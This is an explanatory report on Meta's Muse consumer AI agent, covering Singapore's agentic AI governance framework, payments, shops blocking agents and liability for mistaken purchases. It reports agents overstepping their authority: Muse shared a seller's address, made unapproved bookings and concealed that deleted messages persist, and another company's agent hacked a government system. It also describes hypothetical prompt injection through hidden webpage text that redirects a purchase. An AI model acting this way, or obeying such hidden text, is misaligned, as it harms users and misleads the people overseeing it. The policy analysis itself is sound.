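Singapore's advice to organisations is older and more detailed. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the Agentic AI framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June, according to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026). Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* says the revision drew on responses from more than 60 organisations and added over 10 examples of real deployments.

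IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says people must remain accountable for agents but accepts that nobody can watch every step, because continuous oversight "becomes impractical at scale". Muse could make the mistake in one of IMDA's examples, reported in The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), where an agent harms a patient's health by booking a medical appointment for the wrong date.

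The framework has four parts, which IMDA did not write with Muse in mind. Meta does not appear to have published its own comparison of Muse with the framework, so the assessment below relies on what is publicly known about Muse's design.

#### Limiting risk beforehand

IMDA wants organisations to choose suitable jobs for an agent and to limit its independence, its tools and the data it can reach. *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, from Conventus Law, summarises part of this as "least-privilege access", meaning an agent gets only the access its task requires.

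Muse's separate virtual machines fit this part well, as do permissions that last for one task or a set period. Its range of tasks is a poor fit, because Meta offers an agent that will attempt almost anything a user types, whereas a bank can deploy one that only answers questions about lost cards. Muse's setup on a Mac also falls short of least privilege, because permission to record the screen lets it read much more than the app the user wants it to work in. Meta does not appear to have published a list of everyday tasks it considers too risky for Muse, or explained why it allows the others.

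#### Making people accountable

Organisations should decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. In its answer to a parliamentary question from Sylvia Lim on 6 May, MDDI (2026) said that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review.

Meta's rule that Muse must ask before each purchase meets that standard if it works every time. An employee's complaint about a non-refundable Airbnb booking raises some doubt about whether it does. Muse also sent a seller's home address to a stranger, which is just as irreversible, under a general permission to answer buyers.

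Approval is also a safeguard only if users consider what they are approving. The ministry warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. Someone whose Muse has found 40 good deals on eBay may well approve the next purchase without reading it. Meta could measure how quickly people tap "allow" and how often they refuse, but no such figures appear to be public.

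The framework also covers accountability inside the organisation. MDDI (2026) told Cai Yinzhou, another MP, that organisations should have clear governance structures with designated oversight roles. It is not publicly clear who has those roles for Muse in Singapore.

#### Technical controls

IMDA recommends testing agents before release, launching them gradually, monitoring them continuously and limiting them to approved services. According to Conventus Law, the tests should cover whether an agent completes whole tasks, follows its rules and uses its tools accurately.

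Meta has done several of these things. Its staff tried Muse for months before the American launch, Sentinel checks what leaves each machine, and Meta released the product in three other countries before Singapore. The slow release may not have been a safety measure, since the cost of running Muse was one reason for it, but it had some of the same benefits. Several problems, including the Marketplace sale, emerged in North America before anyone in Singapore could download the app.

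Meta arranges Muse's connectors with known companies, so they work somewhat like a whitelist, but Muse's browser can open ordinary websites that nobody at Meta has approved. This makes test results more important. The largest gap in the public evidence is that Meta has not published how often Muse completes an errand or how often Sentinel lets through something it should have stopped. An organisation buying an agent could demand these figures before signing a contract, but a person downloading an app doesn't have the bargaining power to do so.

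CSA published its own security advice on 17 June in an addendum for owners of agentic systems, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026). In practice, Muse's owner is Meta, since users can't inspect or change the software that protects them.

#### Helping users take responsibility

Under the last part of the framework, users should take some responsibility, but only after the organisation has given them the information and training they need. The measures in MDDI's answer to Lim included telling people at the outset that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and what data it can access.

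Muse shows new users a warning that it may make mistakes, and it also shows them its notes and activity record. But TIME found that Muse has instructions not to mention that "forgotten" messages may remain visible, which is hard to reconcile with this part. Training users is also easier for an employer, who can send staff on a course, than for Meta, which has to rely on help pages and sign-up screens that many people skip.

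The people Muse writes to also need to know when a program wrote the message. The keyboard buyer in Toronto received "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, and nothing in the published reports suggests that the message was labelled as written by a program. In November, the agencies left this disclosure to users. Meta could do it more reliably by adding a short label to every message Muse sends, with the option to remove it.

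### Does the framework fit a consumer agent?

The framework is voluntary, so Meta would face no penalty simply for ignoring it. Singapore has no AI-specific law, as Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* notes, and relies on general laws and industry-specific guidelines. When Andre Low asked in October 2025 how the government planned to regulate agents, MDDI (2025) replied that broad laws such as the PDPA, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act already cover many AI risks. An organisation that breaks one of these laws is responsible even if it followed the framework.

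If the PDPC had to decide whether Meta's security arrangements were reasonable, it could still consider the framework's recommendations, since IMDA is legally the same body. But it wouldn't have to treat the framework as the test. Cai asked what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy agents acting without human review. The ministry listed good practices, such as controls that match the system's risks and autonomy, but didn't name a legal standard. IMDA published a separate discussion paper in May on legal responsibility for agents.

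The framework is mainly for "organisations looking to deploy agentic AI", whether they build an agent or buy one. This assumes that an organisation stands between the agent and the public and can test the agent, restrict it and answer for its mistakes, as a bank can with an agent it buys. When a person downloads Muse, only Meta is in that position.

When Meta sells Muse to private individuals, it seems more sensible to expect Meta to meet all four parts itself than to expect someone planning a family dinner to set up a governance structure. Meta might argue that it only supplies the tool and that each user deploys it. Even then, it would be expected to build in controls and let customers limit the agent's tools, because the legal guide *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* treats technology providers as another main audience.

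A home baker who lets Muse answer customers is in a different position, because the guide's examples of organisations that should consider the safeguards include an online retailer whose agents handle refunds. The baker is doing something similar on a very small scale. The baker would have to decide which replies need approval, and Meta would still be responsible for how well the approval system works.

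### The British scheme

Paul Arnold, chief executive of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, published a statement on Muse on 24 November, the day it launched in Britain. According to the ICO, Meta has committed to a "voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme" that will let the regulator examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as they develop.

Under such a scheme, the regulator could ask Meta for information that outsiders can't get, such as how many people have complained of messages about bank accounts that aren't theirs, and what Meta found when it searched its records. The regulator might also notice a rise in a particular kind of mistake before journalists did.

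In its statement, the ICO doesn't specify what Meta must report, how often, or whether the public will see any of it. How much the scheme achieves will depend on these details. Meta joined voluntarily, so it could presumably leave, but it would still have to comply with British data protection law. This gives the ICO more influence over Meta than the word "voluntary" suggests.

No similar arrangement between Meta and a Singapore agency appears to be public. IMDA or the PDPC may be talking to Meta privately, as regulators often do. Publicly, the ICO named Muse and said what it expected of Meta, while Singapore's agencies described a category of product and told its users how to protect themselves.

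Singapore does work closely with other AI companies. *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* describes an agentic AI sandbox, a controlled trial, that the government runs with Google. Teo said that the government would have little credibility in governing agents without trying them itself. The sandbox is meant for the government to learn from its own trials, but it shows that a company and the authorities can agree to examine an agent together.

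The clearest gap is in incident reporting. OpenAI discovered in August that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government system in June, but did not tell Australian authorities until weeks later. After that case, MP Alex Yam asked whether AI developers must promptly notify Singapore's authorities of incidents. According to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026), Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies taking responsibility, but that organisations also had to protect themselves. He said the government would keep reviewing its reporting rules, but did not point to any general duty on AI developers to report incidents.

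The PDPA requires Meta to report serious data breaches, but many of an agent's mistakes aren't data breaches. If Muse booked a hotel in Singapore without permission, Meta would probably have no duty to tell a regulator, and the public might learn of the incident only if the customer complained publicly.

### The case for guidance

The government argues for guidance partly because the errors, risks and safety issues that agents create are "honestly not completely well understood", as Teo said in July (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). A law written now might forbid something harmless and miss the mistakes that turn out to be common.

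Guidance is also quicker to change. IMDA revised the framework four months after publishing it, and Teo has called it an incomplete solution that must remain a live document.

In a reply to the MP Alex Yeo on 7 July, MDDI (2026) said that its decision to regulate depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. It added that guidelines that are voluntary at first can give agencies useful feedback for later policies. As an example of a gap that Parliament had closed with a specific law, the ministry cited the law against digitally manipulated content about election candidates.

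Techgoondu's *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (2026) describes a similar preference in the PDPC's July guidelines. It reports that the government would rather help people understand AI products and judge for themselves which to trust than add more regulation. This approach leaves companies room to experiment, and people in Singapore got Muse before those in Britain or the European Union. It is hard to know whether the rules contributed much to the earlier launch, since Meta also had commercial reasons to choose Singapore.

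### The case for binding duties

Relying on advice leaves the most work to the people with the least information. To follow the November advisory, a Muse user has to judge how sensitive each account is, find settings in several apps, read a privacy policy and watch for unexpected changes. Some people will do this carefully, but many will tap through the setup screens to get on with a task such as booking a restaurant.

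Even a perfectly careful user could prevent only some of Muse's known failures. Robb could have chosen to approve each Marketplace reply, and an Android user can stop Muse from reading Signal notifications. But only Meta can fix Muse's security flaws or trace the stray bank balances, so a rule meant to prevent such problems has to apply to Meta.

Several MPs have pressed the government on binding rules. Lim asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, and Cai asked whether the ministry would make requirements mandatory where the consequences are serious. Low had earlier asked whether the government's plan would include new legislative powers. Their questions suggest doubts about relying on voluntary rules, but they aren't proposals for binding ones. The ministry told Lim that it would watch how different sectors use agents and adjust the framework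 as needed, and it referred Cai to its July answer. Neither reply gave a date for binding rules or named an event that would lead to them.

In a LinkedIn post in September, Teo said AI would eventually need something like the "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations" that keep passengers safe in civil aviation. She also thought the safeguards needed more research and testing first, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), so the disagreement is largely about timing. Her comparison fits the voluntary approach a little awkwardly, because airline passengers don't have to inspect the aircraft themselves.

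The case for a general law on agents is still fairly weak under the ministry's July test, because the harm publicly linked to Muse has been limited and existing law covers part of it. The case for a narrow duty to report incidents is much stronger. Users can't report failures they never see, many failures fall outside existing law, and the reports would give the government the information it says it needs before writing other rules. A duty to label an agent's messages would also cost Meta little and would help people who never agreed to deal with Muse.

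### A registry for agents

The most concrete proposal in Parliament was a national registry where others could check an agent's identity and what its user has authorised it to do. The MP Tin Pei Ling proposed it on 4 November, two days before the advisory, arguing that agents need to be identifiable and accountable because they act on people's behalf, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026).

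Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aims but did not commit to the registry. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports her view that trust depends on knowing who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it. Teo (2025) had raised the question of accountability a year earlier, in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*. Lau answered that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us", and that someone behind the agent must always do so.

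Several agencies are working on ways to identify agents. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox whether the Domain Name System, which connects website names to the computers behind them, could also identify agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system to check an agent's identity and authority before a financial transaction. GovTech is building an internal registry of the government's own agents and the officers responsible for them. Lau said the government would assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed. Lau also said Singapore would promote common testing tools for agents when it chairs ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, in 2027.

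With a registry, the buyer in Toronto might have learned that he was talking to Muse and that it had no authority to invite him to Robb's home. This would have worked only if Robb had defined Muse's authority that precisely. If the registry had listed its permission as "may reply to buyers", the invitation would have appeared to be authorized.

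## How does Muse pay, and which shops let it in?

In the United States, Muse can pay with a one-time card from Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe, so the shop never gets the customer's real card number. Stripe doesn't offer these cards to customers in Singapore, who probably have to pay through a partner's app, use an ordinary card or finish the payment themselves. Amazon blocks Muse, and several other large companies block AI agents in general, but Walmart plans to give agents their own profiles.

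### One purchase, from search to checkout

Suppose an American asks Muse for trail running shoes, and it finds a pair for US$120 plus US$11 for delivery. Muse puts them in the shop's basket and checks how the shop takes payment. If a shop accepts Link, as Stripe says more than a million businesses do, Muse can use a payment method the customer has already saved. But this shop has only an ordinary card form, so Muse needs a card number to enter.

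Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, describes what happens next, though Meta may have changed some details for Muse:

1. The agent sends Link a "spend request" with the total of US$131, the shop's name and web address, and a description of the purchase.
2. The customer approves or refuses it. In Muse, the total appears in the chat.
3. After approval, Link creates a card number that works once.
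4. The agent puts the number, expiry date, security code and billing address into the shop's form.
5. The shop charges the one-time card, and the money comes from a card or bank account in the customer's Link wallet.

The customer has 30 minutes to respond before the request expires, which limits what Muse can do overnight. If it finds a bargain at 3am, it will probably have to ask again in the morning, when the item may be gone.

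Some shops show the tax or delivery charge only after the buyer has entered a card. The agent can then ask Link to raise the limit. The customer has to approve the new total, so a mistaken or hijacked agent can't turn an approved US$131 into US$500.

The description is less dependable than the amount because the agent writes it. It must be at least 100 characters long, and the user reads it when deciding whether to approve the payment. For a one-time card, the agent also supplies the shop's name. An agent that has misunderstood the task could describe the shoes its user wanted when a different pair is in the basket. Developers can add a list of items and prices to the request, but the agent supplies that too. Looking at the basket in Muse's browser is a better check.

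At shops that use Stripe's own checkout, an agent can pay with a token (a code that stands in for the card), and Link itself identifies the seller. To help agents find the right field, Stripe adds a block to the page that software can read but people can't see. An attacker could hide text in a fake checkout in a similar way, so an agent shouldn't trust hidden instructions just because they look like Stripe's.

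Stripe also advises developers to save the card number straight to a file, because a number in the agent's ordinary output could end up in the language model's input or in a log. This fits Meta's promise that Muse can't see payment methods. A leak after the purchase would do little harm, since the number would no longer work.

### What each company learns

The table combines Stripe's account with the way card payments normally work.

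| Company | What it learns | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The items, the buyer's name and delivery address, and the one-time card number | The real card number |
| The card network | The one-time card number, the shop, the amount and the time | Usually, the list of items |
| Stripe | The customer's identity, real payment method, shop, total and description of the purchase | The rest of the chat |
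| Meta | The items, the shop, the price, the address and the chat that led to the order | The real card number |

Stripe learns the customer's real payment method and what the purchase is for. The customer's bank sees a charge to the saved card but has no obvious way to see the agent's description of the purchase. Meta's policy forbids its staff to look at Meta's copy of that description.

The one-time card mainly protects against theft of the card number. It doesn't make the purchase anonymous, because the shop still needs to know where to send the shoes and can recognise a returning customer from their delivery or email address.

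### What works in Singapore

As of late November 2026, Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* still limited agent payments to American and Canadian customers. The restriction applies to the buyer, so an American could have Muse buy from a shop in Singapore with a one-time card, but a Singapore resident could not.

| Way to pay | Can someone in Singapore use it with Muse? |
|---|---|
| Link's one-time card | No |
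| A partner's connector | Probably for some purchases, but the payment method is unclear |
| A local bank's Visa or Mastercard | Probably, at shops that admit Muse |
| PayNow | Probably only if the user makes the payment |

Koh writes that Muse will be able to order groceries through its partners' apps but doesn't explain how the customer pays. Grab, Shopee and Lazada could each handle payment in one of two ways. The partner could charge the customer's saved card or wallet balance in its app, so Meta wouldn't need to handle the card. Or Muse could fill the basket and send the customer to the partner's app to pay, which takes longer but gives the customer another chance to check the order.

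Some British shops, where customers can save a payment method, seem to use the first arrangement, but Singapore's partners may have chosen a different one. A small order, such as a packet of batteries, would show which arrangement a connector uses without risking much money.

A shop's website handles a Visa card from a Singapore bank much like any other Visa card, so Muse should be able to use one from its secure storage. The bank may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment through a check called 3D Secure, usually in the bank's app or with a code sent to their phone. Users should complete this check themselves, because Singapore's agencies advise people never to share one-time passwords with an agent.

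An ordinary card also lacks the main advantage of Link's card, a number that works only once. If someone later steals the shop's records, they may find a card number that still works. People who already have a virtual card with a low spending limit can reduce the risk by using it for Muse.

PayNow is harder for an agent to use. Stripe's *Accepting a digital wallet in Singapore* describes it as the national real-time payment network, and many shops accept it through SGQR, a single QR code for several payment schemes. The customer normally scans the code and confirms the transfer in a banking app, which the agencies say agents should not have access to. Muse could in principle prepare the order and leave the user to scan the code, if the checkout page doesn't time out first.

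Shop Pay, the wallet of the e-commerce company Shopify, could become another option. Meta said in September that Muse would support it soon, but did not say in which countries.

Singapore's banks are also preparing for agents that pay. DBS and UOB appear to have run small trials with the card networks in early 2026, using their own customers' cards. Such trials show that an agent can buy things with a local card, but they usually involve a particular agent and a few chosen shops, so they don't establish that a DBS customer can pay through Muse. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's planned check on agents' identity and authority could eventually matter more, because it might apply to every bank.

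### How can a shop tell that a visitor is an agent?

Websites have tried for decades to recognise bots. A shop can check how quickly a visitor clicks, whether the browser behaves normally, and whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre. It can also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

These methods work badly for agents like Muse. Its browser runs in Meta's cloud, so its connection resembles that of a scraper (a program that copies pages in bulk) or a thief testing stolen cards. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists being mistaken for a scraper among the reasons agents get blocked. Even a shop that welcomes agents can block them by mistake. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, mentions human-verification checks stopping agents at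 Walmart.

An agent could simply state its name with each request, but a fraudulent bot could state the same name. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals with this by using digital signatures. In outline:

1. The agent's developer keeps a secret key, and shops can look up the matching public key in a directory.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign its request to the shop. The signature covers the shop's web address, the time, and whether the agent is browsing or paying.
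3. The shop checks the signature with the public key.

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and a copied signature should fail if someone uses it at another shop or after a short time. The shop can then let a recognised agent through while still blocking unknown bots.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the customer wants the shoes. A genuine Muse agent could have misread its instructions, or a prompt injection could have changed them. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is meant to provide evidence of what the customer authorised. Suppose the customer agrees to "trail running shoes, size 42, up to US$140, by Friday". The system makes a signed record of those limits, and the shop or bank can check the order against it, so an order for US$180 would fail.

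The record's usefulness depends on what the user signed. If Muse had proposed size 43 and the user had approved it without looking, the record would still show an authorised purchase, even though the shoes were the wrong size. A vague permission such as "buy what I need for the trip" would be almost useless as evidence.

*Meta's Muse Launches as the Biggest Cross-App AI Agent Yet* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, set up a working group in April 2026 on authentication for agents. A common standard would help shops, which don't want separate systems for Visa, Mastercard and each agent. Passkeys are a natural starting point because people already use them to confirm logins.

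| Project | Main purpose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Letting a shop recognise a known agent | Whether the agent understood its user |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Recording what the customer authorised | Whether the customer read it carefully |
| FIDO Alliance's working group | Agreeing common ways to authenticate agents and their users | When shops and agents will adopt them |

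The card companies' systems compete, but a shop could sensibly use both, first to identify the agent and then to check that the customer agreed to the order. Cohen instead describes them as rivals for the same role. Even with both, the shop would still need ordinary fraud checks, because a thief with a stolen card could use a genuine agent.

Muse may not yet use any of this. Amazon complained in September that the agent doesn't identify itself while browsing. By October, Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others had begun developing an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, according to ClawBeat. Meta could help shops recognise Muse sooner by signing its requests, though this would also make the agent easier to block.

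### Who blocks agents, and who admits them?

Koh names Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Amtrak as companies that block outside agents. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, 2026, The Verge) gives more detail on most of them.

| Company | What it does | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse from Amazon.com | Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' logins and bypasses personalised pages |
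| JPMorgan Chase | Keeps agents out of customer accounts | Security |
| Delta Air Lines | Stops agents from booking tickets | None reported |
| Amtrak | Blocks agents, according to users | None reported |
| Yelp | Admits agents that pay for its data | It requires them to join its licensing programme |
| Walmart | Plans separate profiles for agents | To keep agents' purchases apart from customers' own |

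The evidence is weakest for Amtrak, the American passenger railway. Neely mentions only users' reports, and an ordinary anti-bot system could explain those even if Amtrak had made no decision about agents. Koh attributes the blocks in general to security concerns and commercial conflicts of interest, but that doesn't establish why each company acted.

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Users saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, and accused Muse of scraping account data. It also objects to Muse storing logins at all. Meta had already said that Muse can't see the logins it uses, but that doesn't fully answer the objection.

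Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Meta responds to such blocks by arguing that a business that turns away an agent also turns away the customer behind it. Amazon's comparison is weaker if Muse only carries out a customer's instructions in the customer's own account, since it is then more like a friend who places an order for someone. Muse looks much more like the delivery app if it also compares sellers, steers the choice and collects a commission, as Meta plans.

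The reported block concerns Amazon.com. It is unclear whether Amazon's Singapore store treats Muse in the same way.

Walmart's planned agent profiles, which Koh wrote in October were coming "soon", would avoid some of Amazon's objections. Customers would create the profiles from their existing accounts, so Walmart would know that an agent was shopping and for whom. It could also keep a birthday present chosen by an agent from affecting the customer's own recommendations. Walmart has expected outside agents for some time, and an executive said in PYMNTS's *Walmart Prepares for a Future Where AI Shops for Consumers* that common industry protocols would govern how they reach its systems.

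### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon is also suing Perplexity, an AI search company, over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser. The case shows how far American law helps a shop that wants to keep agents out.

On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on the meaning of "access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but the shopper's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore found that the user, not Perplexity,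 was accessing Amazon's computers.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That statement could matter a great deal if it was about how Comet reaches Amazon, because the August decision rests on that point. The case continues, and no court has made a final ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law.

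The August decision probably protects Muse less than it protects Comet, because Muse's browser runs on Meta's servers, which communicate directly with the shop. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), warns that agents carry more legal risk if their requests don't pass through the user's computer. Meta could still argue that the user gives the orders and that the virtual machine is the user's computer in another place. No court appears to have decided that point.

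The ruling also leaves shops free to enforce their terms of service and to block agents by technical means. It doesn't bind courts in Singapore, which has its own law on unauthorised access to computers.

### Security, or advertising and customer data?

One main explanation for the blocks is that agents endanger customers' accounts. The other is that shops lose money and information when an agent browses for a customer, because it doesn't spend time on sponsored products or make impulse purchases at the checkout.

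A company worried mainly about security should let in an agent that identifies itself, uses a safe login and pays with a limited card. A company protecting its business should care more about who controls the sale, and might let agents in for a fee. These differences help show which motive a company has, though not perfectly.

The security explanation fits banks well. A hijacked agent could move a customer's savings, and banks earn relatively little from advertising. Charles Schwab, the American broker, also cites security for its block. Singapore's agencies, which have no advertising business to protect, also advise keeping agents out of banking.

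Yelp fits the commercial explanation just as well. A licence fee pays Yelp for its restaurant reviews and listings when nobody is visiting the site to see them, but it doesn't make an agent safer.

Amazon has both security and commercial reasons for blocking Muse. Its complaints about hidden identity and stored logins are real security concerns, and Meta could resolve at least the first. But Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages, and its spokesperson claimed a right to decide whether to take part. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon had told other companies' bots to stay away before Muse existed. At the time, the independent analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas said that if AI shopping was the future, "Amazon wants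 to build it itself", according to Digiday.

In the Perplexity case, Amazon had to support its claims with evidence. Cooley reports that the appeals judges found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence of other harm comparatively weak. The judges were considering Comet, at an early stage of the case, so their view doesn't establish that Muse, which holds logins in Meta's cloud, is secure. But it does make security a less persuasive explanation for Amazon's general policy.

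Amazon would probably still want to restrict Muse even if Meta solved every security problem. The clearest evidence would be if Meta offered to sign Muse's requests and use agent profiles like Walmart's, and Amazon still refused. Security alone would hardly explain that refusal.

Delta's motives are harder to judge. Airlines have good reason to fear bots that hold seats without paying for them, but they also earn money by selling extras during booking. The published reports don't show which mattered more to Delta.

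### What the Singapore partners gain

Meta's eight Singapore partners chose to cooperate, although they face many of the same risks as Amazon. The obvious benefit is extra orders. If a user asks Muse for a rice cooker and Muse can order from Lazada but not Shopee, Lazada has a good chance of getting the sale. Shopee then has a reason to join, even if it would prefer that neither company had joined.

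A connector also gives the partner more control than it has when Muse opens its website. The partner can decide how the customer pays and can recognise Muse without guessing from clicks and network addresses.

Working with Muse also has drawbacks for the partners. Koh says Muse can use the connected apps to find the most competitive prices. This helps shoppers, but it makes it harder for Shopee or Lazada to win a sale through a familiar app, a prominent position in the search results or a sponsored listing. Partners may also have to pay Meta a commission. The terms of their agreements aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which partners benefit overall.

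Small businesses have less choice. A neighbourhood shoe shop can't easily negotiate a connector with Meta, and its website may have an anti-bot system that blocks agents even though the owner never chose to block them. The shop could then lose customers who shop through agents. Some small shops may join through a larger company instead. Neely notes that Google has automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in checkout by agents.

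### Could Muse favour its partners?

Muse could favour partners even if Meta never told it to, because connectors are easier for it to use than ordinary websites. An agent may reasonably choose the seller where it is most likely to complete the task. Shops that block Muse will tend to drop out of its suggestions, however low their prices are.

A commission would also give Meta a financial reason to favour partners. Suppose a hotel room costs S$200 through a partner and S$190 on the hotel's own website, and the partner pays Meta a commission, assumed here to be 5%. If Muse booked through the partner, Meta would earn S$10 and the user would pay S$10 more than by booking direct. Meta could earn the commission without hiding the cheaper room, because Muse could stop searching once it had found an acceptable room through the partner.

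No public evidence shows that Muse does this, and Meta has reason to prevent it, because a user who keeps finding lower prices elsewhere will stop trusting the agent with purchases. Amazon has an interest in making outside agents look unreliable. It told the court that Perplexity's assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges weren't persuaded that this was a serious harm.

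It would be fairly easy to test whether Muse favours its partners. A researcher could give it 50 shopping requests, half with the lowest total price at a partner and half with the lowest at another shop. An agent that always chose the lowest price would buy from a partner 25 times. If Muse did so 40 times, the researcher could repeat the test with the connectors turned off, so that Muse had to use the browser everywhere. If partner purchases then fell sharply, that would suggest Muse had mostly been choosing partners because the connectors were easier to use. If they stayed high, favouritism would be a more likely explanation, though Muse might also prefer well-known shops for their reputation.

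Until someone runs such a test, users can ask Muse which sites it checked and which ones it couldn't open. For a hotel or flight, they can also ask for the price on the company's own website, which may be low enough to justify spending a few minutes booking by hand.

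## Who bears the loss when Muse makes a wrong purchase?

In Singapore, the user will usually bear the loss, at least at first. The seller can normally hold the user to the order, and the standard grounds for reversing a card payment seldom cover a mistake by the customer's own agent. The user's best claim is against Meta, for purchases Muse made without the approval it was supposed to get. No Singapore court appears to have decided a case about a consumer's AI agent, so much of this is predicted from older law.

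Suppose a user in Singapore asks Muse for a return ticket to Tokyo leaving on "5/3", meaning 5 March. Muse buys a non-refundable S$1,200 ticket for 3 May. That could happen in three ways:

- Muse read the date in the American order and showed the user a booking for 3 May, which the user approved without noticing the mistake.
- The user had only asked Muse to look for fares, and it bought the ticket without asking.
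- A travel website contained hidden text telling AI agents that the March flights were full and that they should book 3 May. Muse followed it and bought the ticket on the airline's real website.

### Does the booking bind the user?

Muse is a program and can't own a ticket or owe S$1,200, so the airline's contract has to be with a person. Singapore courts generally judge what someone agreed to by how it would have looked to the other side, and the airline saw a passenger's name, a travel date and a valid payment. A customer who clicks on the wrong date by hand can't cancel just because they meant another one, and using Muse is unlikely to improve their position.

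The Electronic Transactions Act supports this view. Under section 15, as set out in IMDA's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011), a contract isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed an automated system's actions. IMDA's *Differences between ETA 1998 and ETA 2010* gives the example of a seller whose computer accepts orders as long as there is enough stock. The definition of such a system in Singapore Statutes Online's *Electronic Transactions Act 2010* (2010) includes programs that act "in whole or in part" without human review each time, so it fits Muse even though Muse stops to get approval for some actions. The section also applies when two automated systems deal with each other, as Muse and the airline's booking system would.

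Section 15 doesn't determine whether an order placed by Muse is legally the user's. Singapore's 1998 Act treated a message as a person's own if it came from a system programmed to operate automatically on their behalf. The *Joint IDA-AGC Review of Electronic Transactions Act* (2009) covered attribution as a separate topic, and the 2010 Act has no equivalent rule. A user whose Muse bought a ticket without permission could therefore argue that it wasn't acting on their behalf.

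The airline would have a good argument, because when a human agent exceeds their instructions, the contract can still bind the person they work for if that person made it look as though the agent had authority. The comparison isn't exact, because the airline may not know it is dealing with an agent at all. But the user chose Muse and gave it a card and passport details, while the airline couldn't see what the user had told Muse not to do. A court would probably leave the loss with the user, who could then try to recover it from Meta.

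The Act also has a rule for typing mistakes, but it's unlikely to help. Under section 16, a natural person who makes an input error while dealing with another party's automated system can withdraw the mistaken part if the system gave them no chance to correct it. They must report the error as soon as possible and must not have benefited from the purchase. Muse isn't a natural person, so its errors don't qualify. The user typed "5/3" to Muse, and withdrawing that message wouldn't cancel a contract with the airline.

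A user who took over Muse's browser and picked the wrong date would meet section 16's requirement of being a natural person. But airline websites normally show a summary before payment, which gives the customer a chance to correct the date. An airline can also exclude section 16 by agreement.

### Quoine v B2C2

The user might also argue that the mistake makes the contract void. The leading case on mistakes in automated contracts is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

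Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using its own software. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems, the exchange had almost no orders left. B2C2's programmer had set its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each in that situation, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system then forced two other customers to close their positions and bought ether for them at about that price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) explains that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing them.

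Quoine had relied on unilateral mistake, a rule for cases where one party is mistaken and the other benefits. At common law, the mistake must be about a term of the contract, and the other party must actually know of it. A court can also use its equitable powers if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The courts have not settled whether those powers extend to mistakes about something other than a term.

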